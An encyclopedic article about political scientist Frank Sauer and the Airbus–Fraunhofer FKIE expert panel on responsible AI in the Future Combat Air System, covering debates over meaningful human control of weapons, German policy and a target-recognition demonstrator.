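# Frank Sauer and the expert panel on responsible AI in the Future Combat Air System

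## The combat air programme and its expert panel, 2017 to 2020

Frank Sauer is a German political scientist who works on arms control and the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). From 2019 he sat on an expert panel that the aircraft maker Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE had set up to discuss the responsible use of new technology in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France, Germany and Spain planned FCAS as a new fighter, drones to fly with it and a data network to connect them, all entering service from about 2040. The panel's engineers, officers, officials, researchers and theologians asked which decisions must stay with people in a highly automated weapon.

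### The programme

FCAS dates from 13 July 2017, when the French and German cabinets met in Paris under President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel. Defense News' *France and Germany agree to jointly build new generation fighter jet* (2017) reported that the two governments agreed to study a common successor to the French Rafale and the Eurofighter Typhoon, which had long competed for export orders. Spain joined in 2019. Airbus became the prime contractor for Germany and Dassault Aviation for France. When the two governments gave up the joint aircraft, Rinke's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026) valued the whole programme at €100 billion.

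The core of FCAS was to be a crewed fighter flying with remote carriers, uncrewed aircraft that carry sensors or weapons. Keisinger and Koch, the two men who started the panel, likened the remote carriers to loyal wingmen who protect the pilot. The wider system also included tankers, transport and reconnaissance aircraft, and older fighters still in service. In *Statement German MoD*, Brigadier General Christian Leitges, who led the project at the German defence ministry from about 2021, explained that he expected the biggest advance to come from linking all these aircraft and that the new machines mattered less.

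A data network called the combat cloud was to connect the aircraft. The panel was also known as the FCAS Forum, the name of its website. *Ethics of defence*, a joint article by its members from November 2020, said the cloud would give everyone on a mission the same picture of the situation, plan the actions that followed from it, coordinate them in real time and check the results afterwards.

Here it becomes hard to say who decides to use force. For example, a remote carrier might photograph a truck, software elsewhere in the network might classify it as a missile launcher, and a planning program might propose that a second remote carrier strike it. A pilot many kilometres away might then have a few seconds to agree. A pilot who agrees has approved the strike, but it is much less clear whether the pilot has chosen the target, because machines photographed the truck, classified it and proposed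 the strike.

Militaries break an attack into steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the term "critical functions" for selecting and engaging. Sauer (2021) pointed out in *Stepping back from the brink* that a drone that steers itself between waypoints already performs part of the "finding" step on its own. The debate is mainly about the critical functions, because handing those to a machine means handing over the decision to use force. The standard of meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate, requires that people understand and foresee what a weapon will do, can direct its effects, and remain answerable for them.

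That standard is harder to apply to a network. Before the panel existed, Sauer (2018) observed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* that the "intelligence" behind an autonomous function can be spread across several connected weapons. Nor can anyone tell from the outside how far an aircraft depends on human input. An inspector therefore couldn't settle whether FCAS meets the standard just by confirming that its fighter has a pilot in the cockpit.

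At the panel's meeting in October 2020, Thomas Grohs, the chief architect of FCAS at Airbus, explained the flow of information in the system using the "observe, orient, decide, act" scheme that air forces have long used. He said more about observing and orienting, where software would merge sensor data and help to adapt the mission, than about deciding. How far the system may take decisions away from its operator needed careful thought, and no ethical guideline for it yet existed, according to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). He suggested that designers might build in interruption points, at which the system would make people question a decision. In his account of a system that still existed only on paper, the operator would keep ultimate control and responsibility, and digital support would allow faster and better-informed decisions.

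### How the panel began

The panel grew out of existing cooperation between Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE on the technical groundwork for FCAS. Florian Keisinger and Wolfgang Koch organised it. Keisinger, a historian by training, ran the FCAS campaign at Airbus. Koch, a physicist and professor of computer science at the University of Bonn, was chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE.

The panel first met on 26 September 2019 in the small Bavarian town of Bad Aibling. Twenty-one people attended, including five from the defence ministry and three from Airbus, according to the attendance lists in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* (2023). Grohs introduced the system, and a colonel from the ministry's planning staff set out what the customer needed. Talks on geopolitics and international law followed, and then the theologian Ellen Ueberschär spoke about the ethical limits on new technology. In the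 last half hour, the participants compared what they expected of the group.

On 14 May 2020 the organisers introduced the panel to the public in an hour-long online discussion. Airbus' press release of that day, *Future Combat Air System* (2020), announced an independent group that would "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails for the project. Six members and guests spoke, including Sauer, who argued for keeping a human in the system as a brake on escalation at machine speed. According to Tran's report from the event, *Artificial Intelligence, the Future Combat Air System and Shaping a Way Ahead* (2020), Grohs admitted that engineers so far had few ethical requirements to work with and expected the panel to draw up the list.

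The first long working session took place in Berlin on 1 and 2 October 2020. It began with a dinner on the Thursday, followed by a full day on the Friday with six presentations and a novelist's commentary. The participant list has thirty names. Bruno Kahl, the president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, forecast that by 2040 adversaries would be faster and friend and foe harder to tell apart on the battlefield. Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop for the armed forces, worried that the human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system, leaving nobody who felt responsible for a death. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor from Vienna, and Koch both spoke on how to build values into a technical design. The organisers called the meeting "constitutive", and participants asked for more time to talk to each other at the next one.

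### Who sat on it, and what it could do

The panel was broad by the standards of the arms industry. Grohs and Bruno Fichefeux, the head of FCAS at Airbus, were permanent members. The defence ministry sent its FCAS project leader, Brigadier General Gerald Funke, and the foreign ministry sent arms control officials. The deputy chief of the air force and staff of the intelligence service attended meetings. The participants from outside government and industry were researchers at think tanks and universities, two Protestant theologians, staff of the political foundations attached to Germany's parties, and the novelist Nora Bossong. In 2020 the panel had no one from France or Spain, although both countries would own the weapon jointly with Germany. The organisers wanted to widen the group in time, but in October 2020 the engineers still had no official exchange on ethics with either partner country.

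Members received no pay. Fraunhofer FKIE described them as committed solely to their conscience, and the organisers added that members' views did not have to match those of their employers or the hosts. The organisers planned two meetings a year and promised to publish the results. The published minutes cover the discussions at some length but do not attribute most remarks, so a reader often cannot tell an Airbus engineer's opinion from an arms control researcher's.

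The panel could advise and propose guard rails, but it had no power to decide. The ministries would set the military requirements, the companies would design the aircraft, and parliaments would vote the money. Leitges hoped the panel would give the engineers "hints".

Yet some panel members did make decisions in their day jobs, as the organisers had intended. Dirk Hoke, then head of Airbus's defence division, said in an interview that he wanted members who could lay the groundwork for FCAS and ultimately make decisions (SLDinfo, *FCAS Expert Commission on the Responsible Use of Technologies*, 2020). Other members could influence decisions quickly by persuading Funke or Grohs, but the panel gave them no other way to do so.

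In a statement that Tran's article reproduces, Funke had already ruled out any technical concept that would let a system authorise a person's death solely on the logic of an algorithm. He also had a practical reason to welcome a public debate, because parliament had to approve every large payment for FCAS and arms programmes cause friction there. Hoke said in an interview that a project lasting some twenty years would be hard to carry through without a discussion in society at large. He also insisted that FCAS must be exportable, because sales abroad would help to justify its cost. Funke and Hoke therefore had several motives from the start, which is one reason why people later asked how independent such a panel could be.

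### Sauer's place on the panel

Sauer was on the side of the debate that wants binding rules. Since 2010 he has belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scholars that later co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He also served on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a separate research group, and he works on nuclear weapons as well. During the FCAS panel's early years he was a senior researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, the university of the German armed forces. He is now Head of Research at the university's Metis Institute, a strategy institute, and his staff page there, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, lists the FCAS panel among his advisory posts.

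Sauer, a scholar from the campaign against autonomous weapons, was now advising on a combat aircraft. In the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*, where members gave their reasons for taking part, he said he thought it important to explore and use technological possibilities to the full while maintaining human control and responsibility. Many campaigners would have left out the part about using technology to the full, but it matches what he had written in 2018. He had then recommended AI to the German armed forces for logistics, maintenance and the analysis of large databases, and objected specifically to giving up human control over the critical functions.

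Sauer is on the attendance lists for all seven events that the panel documented: Bad Aibling, the online launch, the Berlin meeting, two sessions in 2021, one in October 2022 and one in March 2023. Only one working-session agenda, for 1 October 2021, lists him as a speaker. He, Leitges and a diplomat shared an item on the United Nations talks about autonomous weapons. His contributions to the other working sessions cannot be reconstructed from the minutes.

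### What the panel was for

The organisers set out their aims in April 2020 in *Behörden Spiegel*, a German newspaper for public officials. They asked the panel to define the relevant ethical and legal principles and then find ways to build them into the technology. They called this "ethical and legal compliance by design" and believed that no earlier major German defence project had tried it from the beginning.

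In *Defence and responsibility*, Keisinger and Koch also took a more flexible position on human control than the slogans around the launch suggest. Such discussions mostly distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve the machine's action beforehand, and a human "on the loop", who can stop a machine that otherwise acts by itself. Keisinger and Koch considered responsibility more fundamental than either. They argued that automated defences can be justified where people react too slowly or there is too much data, and that automated decisions can be acceptable if they follow rules that people have laid down. In their view, somebody must still judge whether those rules suit the mission and are ethically defensible, and the pilots must know enough about them to have grounds for trust. They also held to the German air strategy of 2016, under which weapons may be used only under the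 control of a human operator.

These commitments are consistent only if writing the rules in advance counts as control. Sauer's 2018 proposal was stricter. Software could select a target, but a human operator would have to approve it before any attack. He allowed an exception for systems that defend against incoming missiles and shells, provided they were fixed in place, such as on a ship or at a base, and operated where the risk to civilians was very low. They could act only under time pressure and against objects without people in them. A remote carrier hunting for launchers over enemy territory would meet hardly any of these conditions. The organisers' wording does not rule out such an aircraft striking under rules written beforehand, although nothing in their article shows that they wanted this.

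The joint article of November 2020, published in the same newspaper, did not settle the matter. The panel had planned it in Berlin as a text in the name of the whole group. Eighteen members signed it, including Sauer, Funke, Grohs and both organisers. As a signatory, Sauer can fairly be held to its contents, but nobody outside the group can know which sentences he wrote or argued over.

The signatories argued that a European system without a high level of automation would be "ineffective, and thus pointless" against the competition. For them, the key question was now how an automated decision in FCAS could remain a human one. This meant deciding which role must irrevocably belong to a human being and how engineers could ensure that in the machine itself. They did not yet have an answer, but thought ethicists and engineers would have to find one together, and soon, while the design was still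 open. They acknowledged that nobody could reliably forecast the technology or the state of the world in 2040.

One objection is that the article concedes too much at the outset. If a system without heavy automation is pointless, then a panel member who finds some automated function unacceptable has to argue against the purpose of the aircraft. Sauer's earlier writing supports the reply that a system's functions can be automated separately. A fighter can fly itself, merge its sensor data and rank possible threats while a person still selects the target and orders the attack. On that reading, he could sign without giving up anything he had argued for. But an "automated decision" that "remains a human decision" can mean a strike that a pilot approves, or one that follows rules a committee approved years earlier, so people who disagreed on this point could all endorse the phrase.

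In April 2021, a year and a half after Bad Aibling, the panel was also still debating what its own task was, as the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) show. One suggestion was to begin with a catalogue of questions specific to FCAS. Members had, however, agreed to work towards "ethics by design" in 2021, and Airbus engineers were preparing a white paper and a demonstration program to give them something definite to discuss.

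## Sauer's case for human control, 2020 to 2023

At the panel's public launch on 14 May 2020, Sauer gave a strategic and a moral reason for keeping people in charge of the use of force. He warned that fighting at machine speed brings "a real risk of escalation at machine speed", so it is prudent to keep people involved as "circuit breakers". He also called it unacceptable to delegate "kill decisions" to a machine, because doing so goes against fundamental human values. The aviation news site FlightGlobal quoted both remarks in its report on the event.

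These reasons require different kinds of human control. A person acting as a circuit breaker must be able to halt or slow an exchange of fire, but could leave the choice of individual targets to software. To meet the moral objection, a person must make the decision to kill.

Sauer set out the whole argument in 2022 in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, a chapter in a book by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. The panel heard a presentation of the book in March 2023. Sauer argued that Germany needed a national guideline on autonomy in weapon systems and could easily write one without weakening its armed forces, the Bundeswehr. He began by granting that such autonomy is neither new nor bad in itself. The Bundeswehr already relied on it in its Patriot air defence missiles and its frigates, and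 he thought it should continue to do so. He saw danger in letting autonomy spread without rules into every kind of operation.

### Three risks

Sauer's first worry was accountability. If a weapon that picks its own targets unlawfully kills civilians, it may be hard to say whether to blame the commander who launched it, the engineers who built it or the officials who approved it. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a joint interview with the retired air force general Ansgar Rieks in Ethics and Armed Forces, panel co-organiser Wolfgang Koch insisted that responsibility never lies with the machine, only with the people who use, build and design it. But that still leaves several groups who could share the blame. Rieks recalled aircraft incidents in which it had been extremely difficult to pin responsibility on a single point. He explained that aviation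 copes by making critical parts very reliable and insuring the rest. Insurance can compensate a bereaved family, but a war crimes court would still have to establish who was responsible.

The second risk was to human dignity, explicitly including that of enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war allow an army to kill. Sauer argued that an army that automates killing on a broad scale treats people as objects. He conceded that it may make no difference to the dead whether a person or an algorithm killed them. His concern was for the society that permits the practice, because it no longer has the killing on its conscience. One can object that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has still decided to kill and may well have the killing on their conscience. This objection is stronger for a single attack than for the widespread automation Sauer had in mind. He also made an exception for self-defence,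 which is important later in the argument.

Third, Sauer feared a "flash war". Financial markets have had flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another so fast that prices collapse within minutes. The weapons of two hostile states might react to each other in a similar way and start a fight that neither government wanted. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can pause both sides of a battle the way a stock exchange can suspend all trading. But this kind of escalation requires both sides to react quickly, so one side that stops to think may be enough to prevent it. Sauer gave no military example, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. The risk doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, since two systems that identified every target correctly could still escalate faster than anyone could follow.

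### Who does what

The first of Sauer's three theses was that specialists had long agreed that their subject was the relationship between people and machines, and that attempts to define a separate class of "autonomous weapons" had never succeeded. Some old weapons can already select and engage targets by themselves, and Sauer expected that almost any future weapon would be able to do so "at the push of a button". A missile launcher might wait for an order in the morning and fire by itself in the afternoon, so neither "autonomous" nor "not autonomous" would describe it all day. Sauer would instead ask who or what does which task, when and where.

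For the same reason, Sauer saw no use in separating "automated" from "autonomous". Rieks separates them with what he calls a straightforward mathematical definition, "100 percent automation equals autonomy." By that definition, a system at 98 percent is just highly automated, and Rieks said a human decision is always involved below 100 percent.

This is easy to remember, but it does little to help classify real cases. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it attacks something. If a soldier launches one and it then finds, chooses and kills a target on its own, a human still decided to launch it. On Rieks's scale it is therefore not autonomous, and neither is a drone that a soldier steers all the way to a tank. The scale also lacks a unit. Rieks did not say what the other two percent would be, and it matters greatly whether they include the choice of target. He was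 not drafting a regulation, though. He shares Sauer's view that autonomy comes in degrees, and he welcomed meaningful human control as a middle way between excluding AI from weapons and using it without limits.

Governments face the same problem when they promise to give up "fully autonomous" weapons. In June 2021 Germany and France submitted a joint paper to the UN talks in Geneva, where states have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The panel discussed the talks that October, and the minutes from the FCAS Forum (2021) summarise the proposal. States would commit never to develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. They would accept conditions on all other lethal weapons with autonomous features: compliance with international law, human responsibility at all times, "appropriate/sufficient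 human control", and safeguards against malfunction and misuse.

The first commitment would require a serious military to give up very little. Rieks thinks sending out a weapon that nobody can control makes no operational sense, even for someone indifferent to ethics. The practical effect of the commitments therefore depends almost entirely on the second one and on what "sufficient" means.

### The frigate and the infantry drone

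Sauer's second thesis was that the form of regulation is clear. He proposed two guard rails. Germany would require meaningful human control over every Bundeswehr weapon. It would also give up any system whose design or use cannot guarantee that control, and any system aimed exclusively at people, such as one that searches for faces, body heat or a particular gait.

He wanted this control to be real and not simulated. People must be able to foresee a weapon's effects and manage them at any time, and those effects must always be traceable to a person. He warned against confusing this with remote control. He noted that the wish to keep weapons under control is old and lay behind the bans on unanchored sea mines and cluster munitions. Autonomy makes it necessary for the first time to write the principle down in general terms.

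Sauer illustrated meaningful human control with a frigate on the high seas that automatically defends itself against approaching hypersonic cruise missiles. He considered this acceptable because a person can exercise meaningful control without constantly intervening. Koch, who used a similar example, described what that control consists of. The software that evaluates threats and assigns weapons runs fully automatically, but the commander has to switch it on deliberately and wouldn't do so while arriving in Kiel during the city's big maritime festival. Specialists have also set its parameters beforehand. The ship is shooting at missiles, far from civilians, and everyone knows who decided to turn the system on.

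In the second example, infantry in a city use a loitering munition against enemy forces. Sauer held that, for ethical and legal reasons, a person must select the target and carry out the attack. A street may contain civilians, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, and their situation can change within seconds. He thought modern Western forces could easily write such differences into their tactics and procedures.

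The examples also reconcile his two remarks from 2020, because the human is a circuit breaker on the frigate but makes the kill decision in the city.

In 2022 the second case was hypothetical for Germany, which had no attack drones. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved the first contracts, worth €536 million, with the start-ups Helsing and Stark Defence, as Space War reported. By November the Bundeswehr was testing these drones in the field. Wiegold (2026) explained in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that a human still supervises the choice of target, although the software handles much of the process and the operator only confirms its steps. If enemy jamming cuts the connection, the drone may fly the last stretch to its target by itself.

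The Bundestag's research service considered such cases in a study of 6 November 2026. It found that losing the ability to intervene does not necessarily end human control, and it listed conditions that experts have proposed. The weapon should attack only a specific target that a person identified beforehand. It should act alone only very briefly and within a very small area, behave predictably, and shut down or return when it reaches those limits. Sauer told Wiegold that this settled the matter and that loitering munitions raise no control problem when used correctly. Wiegold disclosed that he and Sauer host a podcast together.

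This need not be a change of mind. If a soldier has already chosen the particular vehicle, a person has still selected the target, as Sauer demanded in 2022. His requirement that people can manage the effects "at any time" is harder to meet, because once contact is lost, nobody can call off the drone if a child walks up to the vehicle. Much also depends on what "correctly used" means, since an operator who approves whatever the software proposes is close to the simulated control that Sauer warned about.

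The study also weakens the legal half of Sauer's argument about the city. According to the study, as Wiegold quotes it, the law requires an attack to comply with the rules on protecting civilians, whoever or whatever decided on it, but does not specify which decisions a human must take part in. Using a machine that could reliably tell civilians from fighters and weigh the harm to bystanders might therefore be lawful in a city street, though Sauer's ethical reason for human control would still apply.

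The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) outlines a two-part approach in the Geneva talks that closely resembles Sauer's guard rails. It would ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest. Sauer was right about the outline of the rules but too optimistic about how much they had settled, since the jurist Marxsen (2026) finds in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that the concept of human control still needs a more precise definition.

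### Would restraint cost anything?

People often object that Germany's adversaries will not accept any such rules. Rieks said that if Germany banned AI, its opponents "would use it anyway", and he would have met his responsibilities in full but would "lose every conflict".

Sauer's third thesis was that regulation brings no military disadvantage. He granted that other countries might not bind themselves, but thought this hardly mattered because Germany would give up so little. Autonomous weapons that hunt people were out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway. It could still use all other systems against military targets if it kept meaningful control, and the frigate shows how much automation that allows. Rieks's warning is about banning AI, which Sauer never proposed.

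The reply is stronger for defence than for attack. Members of the Bundestag have asked the government whether insisting on human control would make it harder to fend off large drone swarms, but Sauer's rules would let a ship or base shoot at incoming drones automatically. In attacks where a soldier must choose each target, an enemy whose drones choose for themselves may fire first and need far fewer operators. The claim of "no disadvantage" therefore seems too strong. It would be easier to defend the claim that Germany accepts a small disadvantage for good reasons.

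Sauer also doubted that handing over more decisions would help much, because AI was unreliable. His evidence, from 2022, was that self-driving cars had run stop signs that someone had altered slightly with reflective tape, and that image recognition programs had mistaken turtles for rifles and school buses for snow ploughs. He treated the disappointment over self-driving cars as the key example of machines failing in new and complex situations. That example is much less convincing now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. The old image errors are also weak evidence about the software of 2026.

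His point about deliberate deception has held up better, because a weapon is used against an enemy who has reason to deceive it, while few people try to make a taxi crash. The defence ministry's 2026 rules for AI still require testers to check how well a system copes with altered inputs. High-risk systems must also pass certain tests without a single failure, and staff in critical areas must keep practising without AI in case an enemy disrupts it. The rules show that the ministry takes the problem seriously, but they give no error rates. Better software would not remove Sauer's objections about dignity and escalation, and faster software would increase the risk of escalation.

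### The missing German guideline

Sauer complained that Germany had no up-to-date, binding and official policy. Three coalition agreements in a row had rejected weapons beyond human control, but only in a sentence or a short passage. Some papers within the armed forces used outdated definitions. The United States, meanwhile, had had a directive since 2012, and France had adopted its ethics committee's report as a guideline.

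He thought this gap hindered FCAS. Partners who build a weapon together have to agree on standards, then develop, test, certify, buy and operate it, which is difficult when one of them has not said what it will allow. Thomas Grohs of Airbus had said at the launch in 2020 that the neural networks would need a modular design because their behaviour might differ according to each country's ethical understanding. To build that, engineers would need to know Germany's understanding. Sauer added that a clear position would reassure worried citizens and give Germany more influence abroad.

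Germany has since adopted a broader policy than Sauer had asked for. The defence ministry (BMVg) had worked on guidelines for years, according to Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026). BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) took effect on 9 April 2026 and covers all the ministry's uses of AI, including office work. For weapons with autonomous functions, it requires "context-appropriate" human judgement and control within a responsible chain of command. People must understand how the weapon works and interacts with its surroundings, set its rules of use, and fix the mission's goal, types of target, duration and area. They are also responsible for the decision to use it and for any violation of the laws of war.

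The ministry's position has much in common with Sauer's chapter. It also distinguishes control from constant intervention. The ministry wants people to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible but does not require it for every use of a weapon, and it expects to need less human involvement at sea or in air combat than in cities. An unnamed participant had made a similar point at the panel's meeting in October 2021. The ministry's position leaves considerable room for automation in a combat aircraft like the one in FCAS.

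In other respects the ministry differed from Sauer. It defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that primarily serve to kill people and that perceive, decide, act and learn without any human influence. Sauer had dismissed this kind of checklist as useless in practice. The ministry's section on human control does not include his proposed ban on weapons that exclusively target people. The ministry also acknowledges that countries have no common understanding of how to put human control into practice.

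The ministry's own examples show how much the policy might allow. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, asked the ministry when a weapon could act without further human involvement. A spokeswoman answered that the decision to use force remains with people, and gave the example of a ship that fights off missiles, drones or attack boats after a human has released its defences. This is close to Sauer's frigate example, except that attack boats may have crews. Her other example was suppressive fire to rescue isolated soldiers, directed at enemy positions, which normally have people in them. If such a rescue counts as self-defence, which Sauer exempted, the exemption covers a lot of ordinary combat. The spokeswoman did not specify which steps of an attack a human must always decide. In 2020 the government had still told parliament that the decision to use lethal force must remain with a human being.

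The guideline came too late to help the joint fighter, which Germany and France abandoned two months after it took effect.

### Geneva, November 2026

Sauer had wanted Germany to regulate at home first because he had given up waiting for the United Nations. The CCW decides by consensus, and he thought it very unlikely that the great powers would agree on even loosely binding rules in the foreseeable future. Once Germany had its own policy, it could argue credibly for an international one.

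On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks that ran into overtime, the treaty's 128 member states agreed to start developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Most had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) identified Russia as the country that refused "negotiate", and noted that the instrument's legal status is unsettled and that states must draft it by consensus.

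Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and Wiegold wrote that the talks had failed. That is a little harsh, since all the member states, including Russia and the United States, have now accepted a common task and a timetable. But they have not agreed on any rules, and either country can still block a binding text, so Sauer's 2022 forecast has held so far. Germany had its own policy by then, as he had recommended, but according to Eckert its diplomats had been using the Geneva talks to press for more leeway for autonomous weapons.

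## Turning human control into design requirements, 2020 to 2023

Sauer wanted people to be able to foresee and manage a weapon's effects and to trace them to a person. Before engineers can build a system that allows this, someone has to decide what appears on the operator's screen, how long the operator gets to look at it, and how many mistakes are acceptable. The expert panel worked on these questions from October 2020 to March 2023. Its main product was a simulation in which a user checks targets that software has found.

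### From values to requirements

At the Berlin meeting in October 2020, Sarah Spiekermann presented a method called value-based engineering. The first step is to identify whom a system will affect, including people who will never use it, and what could go well or badly for them. This often yields up to 200 values. Managers rank them, and engineers translate the important ones into technical requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, published the method in 2021 as the standard IEEE 7000.

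An FCAS team might start from the value "control" and decide that it requires an operator to see why the software picked out a particular truck. The team could then require the screen to mark the parts of the truck on which the software relied. Koch (2023) explained in *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* that the organisation also keeps a register of the values it pursued and how its engineers dealt with threats to them, so that auditors can check later. The organisation must also consider not investing in the system, which Airbus, as a prime contractor for FCAS, had little reason to do.

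According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, participants in Berlin objected that the method would only produce another "industry list" of values, the kind Spiekermann had just criticised. They also asked how it would hold up under pressure on time and money, and expected different cultures to arrive at very different values. Such differences matter for an aircraft with three owners. The method ensures that somebody asks the ethical questions, but two teams could follow it faithfully and disagree about which strikes to allow. By March 2023 Koch was also explaining to the panel why a standard designed for civilian products might not fully fit FCAS.

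In Berlin, Koch had argued that engineers have to decide which tasks they may delegate to a machine, because people react too slowly to some threats, a point he and Keisinger had already made. He thought it mattered whether a weapon was directed against machines or people. He also warned against deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large numbers of examples. He argued that such software can identify an object but can't explain why it identified it that way, so nobody should simply certify it or let it select targets.

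### A checklist from Brussels

In April 2021 Airbus engineers presented a white paper to the panel, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*. In it, Azzano, Boria and colleagues listed eight uses of AI in the system: planning missions, recognising targets, assembling a picture of the situation, steering swarms, assessing threats and aiming weapons, detecting cyberattacks, training operators and reducing maintenance costs. They considered the last three relatively harmless, but declined to sort all eight into acceptable and unacceptable uses because the functions depend on each other. For example, a mistake in recognising a target could affect the picture of the situation and, through it, the mission plan.

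The engineers then tried out the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of 131 questions in seven categories from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. They applied it to only one of eight uses, target recognition, and only two categories, transparency and accountability. About 90 percent of the questions in those categories applied. Their summary nevertheless reported "full applicability" for FCAS, a broad conclusion from such a limited test. They left for later human oversight and technical robustness, the categories that bear most directly on human control.

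Showing that a question applies to FCAS also proves little, because the same question may apply to many other systems. *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), a presentation by the FCAS Forum, includes the sample question of whether independent third parties can audit the system, which is sensible to ask about almost any software. A participant at the meeting likewise objected that the list suits Facebook or a self-driving car just as well, so no "ethics by design" can follow from it. The participant suggested studying particular uses in detail with the pilots and giving engineers definite requirements. For example, "Do users understand the system?" becomes a requirement only when someone specifies which user must understand what information, and within how many seconds.

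### The search for the SA-22

At the same meeting, Airbus, Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions proposed a demonstrator, a simulation that panel members could try for themselves. In its scenario, a drone flies ahead of the main force and looks for the SA-22, a Russian air defence vehicle also known as the Pantsir. This heavy four-axle truck carries twelve missiles, two double-barrelled cannons and a radar. It needs about five minutes to get ready to fire, and then takes four to six seconds to launch a missile after detecting an aircraft.

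From above, the SA-22 looks much like a heavy construction truck, especially if the crew has covered the weapons with a tarpaulin. Friendly forces drive similar trucks, and some countries mount the SA-22 on German-made ones. Software therefore has to recognise the weapon on top rather than the vehicle underneath. If it has learned the wrong features, it may do well in tests and then mistake a construction truck for an SA-22.

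The first sketch, in the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), let the user choose "Engage", "Ignore" or "Review". By October 2021, in a second set of slides with the same title, the FCAS Forum had replaced these with "Confirm", "Reject", "Review" and "Investigate". Pressing "Engage" orders an attack, whereas pressing "Confirm" agrees that the object is an SA-22 and leaves the decision to attack for later. Confirming is also one of the critical functions if it puts the truck on a list of targets, but a designer can add further checks between the confirmation and the attack.

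The October version had a full script in which enemy forces hold an area around the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, and the mission is to destroy an electrical substation there. Two SA-22 batteries protect the substation, two more move in, and military convoys drive past as a distraction. The user must assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy finds the drone and shoots it down.

One participant asked what exactly the ethical challenge was supposed to be. The hardest decision in the scenario may be whether to destroy the substation at all, since it may also supply homes and hospitals. In the demonstrator, that decision has already been made, and the only task is to identify which trucks are SA-22s. Its presenters acknowledged that the software helped only with classification and that telling civilian from military objects was harder.

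### Thirty seconds or three

The April version gave the user 30 seconds to decide. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, a participant called this very unrealistic for an aeroplane, where a pilot usually has about 3 to 5 seconds and would also have many other changing things to watch.

The proposed remedy was to supply information earlier, for example from satellites, so that the operator would have more time and would know the situation before having to decide. This would make meaningful human control possible. Participants also expected FCAS to largely fly itself, freeing the pilot's attention for such decisions.

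This works well for a fixed target such as a substation, which a planning staff can study for days. An SA-22 driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in five minutes, and several of them change position in the October script. The pilot would then have to check within seconds that the truck on the screen is still the one identified earlier, and that no school bus has stopped beside it. Earlier information does help, because this check is a smaller task than identifying the truck from scratch. But it also moves part of the decision from the pilot to the people who prepared the information, and they need enough time and evidence too.

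### What does 83 percent permit?

The October mock-up showed a percentage next to each suspicious vehicle: 62, 65, 70 and 83. The panel could not agree on what an operator should do with such numbers. One view in the FCAS Forum's minutes was that the rules of engagement, the military's orders on the use of force, would never settle which percentage is enough. On this view, the operator has to be sure, must decide whether 70 or 80 percent is enough, and is legally responsible. Someone speaking from an operator's point of view replied that soldiers always act on probabilities, since fog, stress and haste prevent certainty even without AI. Another participant warned that some people consider 80 percent high and others consider it low.

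There is also a mathematical problem, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that a drone sees 200 heavy trucks and 4 of them are SA-22s. The software flags 90 percent of the SA-22s and 5 percent of the other trucks. On average, it will flag 3.6 of the 4 SA-22s and 9.8 of the 196 others:

3.6 / (3.6 + 9.8) ≈ 0.27

So only about 27 percent of its alarms are right. An operator who has heard that the software is "90 percent accurate" and confirms every alarm will mark about ten harmless trucks as air defence vehicles. If half of the 200 trucks were SA-22s, the same software would be right in about 95 percent of its alarms, because harmless trucks would be much less common.

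The 83 percent in the mock-up is presumably meant as the probability that this truck is an SA-22. An operator can rely on it only if engineers have tested the system in similar surroundings, with a similar share of harmless trucks, and found that about 83 in 100 trucks with that score were SA-22s. A test on a Russian parade ground, for example, would be little evidence that the score is reliable on a Swiss motorway.

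To exercise control, the operator would therefore need to see how often alarms with this score have been right under comparable conditions. Independent evidence would help even more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a radio receiver detects a radar on 80 percent of the flagged SA-22s and mistakenly reports one on 2 percent of the flagged harmless trucks. About 94 percent of the alarms with a radar signal would then be right. The mock-up's designers had thought of this and included a line for signals intelligence. But an SA-22 crew can switch off its radar, so a missing signal doesn't prove that a truck is harmless.

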